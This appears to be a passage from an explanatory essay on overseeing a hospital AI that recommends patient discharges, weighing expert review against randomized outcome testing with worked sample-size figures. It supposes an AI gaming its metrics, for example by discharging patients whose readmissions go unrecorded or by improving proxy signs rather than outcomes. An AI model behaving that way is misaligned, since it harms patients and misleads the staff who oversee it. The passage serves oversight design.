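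People can still test an assistant on cases where they know the answer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. Of the 392 comments that named a specific strength or weakness of the AI reviewers compared with human ones, 260 named weaknesses. People may write more about faults, so the count doesn't measure quality, but it shows that experts can find fault with an AI reviewer while they still understand the subject. Once experts no longer understand the subject, the hospital needs cases whose answers don't depend on their judgement, such as old files where staff already know what happened to the patient.

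### Can the hospital judge by results?

Even if hospital staff can't follow the AI's reasoning about when to discharge patients, they can test its recommendations by their results. They could discharge a randomly chosen half of the patients when the AI recommends and the rest under the old rule, then compare how many in each group come back. Being good at arguing wouldn't help the AI in this test, provided that it doesn't choose the groups or record the results.

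Suppose the hospital network discharges 1,000 patients a week, and the AI's choices raise the readmission rate from 10 to 12 percent. By the usual formula, the network needs about 3,800 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or about eight weeks of discharges. That wait seems reasonable for a harm that doctors can mostly correct when the patient returns.

Slow harms are harder to catch this way. If the AI chooses the wrong technique for a hip operation, the hip might fail after ten years, by which time the hospital will have replaced the AI several times. Staff can watch early signs such as pain at six months, but they have to know which signs predict failure, and an AI trained on those signs may learn to improve them without improving the hips.

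Some harms never appear in the figures. The AI could lower its recorded readmissions by discharging patients at the edge of the network's area first, because the network doesn't record their return to hospital. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that AI systems make errors in patterns that a review of their output doesn't detect, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. If the AI is very capable, those supervisors again face the problem of understanding what it is doing.

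Checking by results is least suitable when the harm is irreversible. If the AI's choices raised deaths after discharge from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have the same chance of noticing. That would take 47 weeks and lead to about 24 extra deaths. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that rolling back an agent's actions may be impossible once it has done something consequential and irreversible. The hospital can require a person to approve such decisions in advance, but that person will have to understand the case unless the safe answer is obvious, as it is when the choice is to leave an urgent referral urgent.
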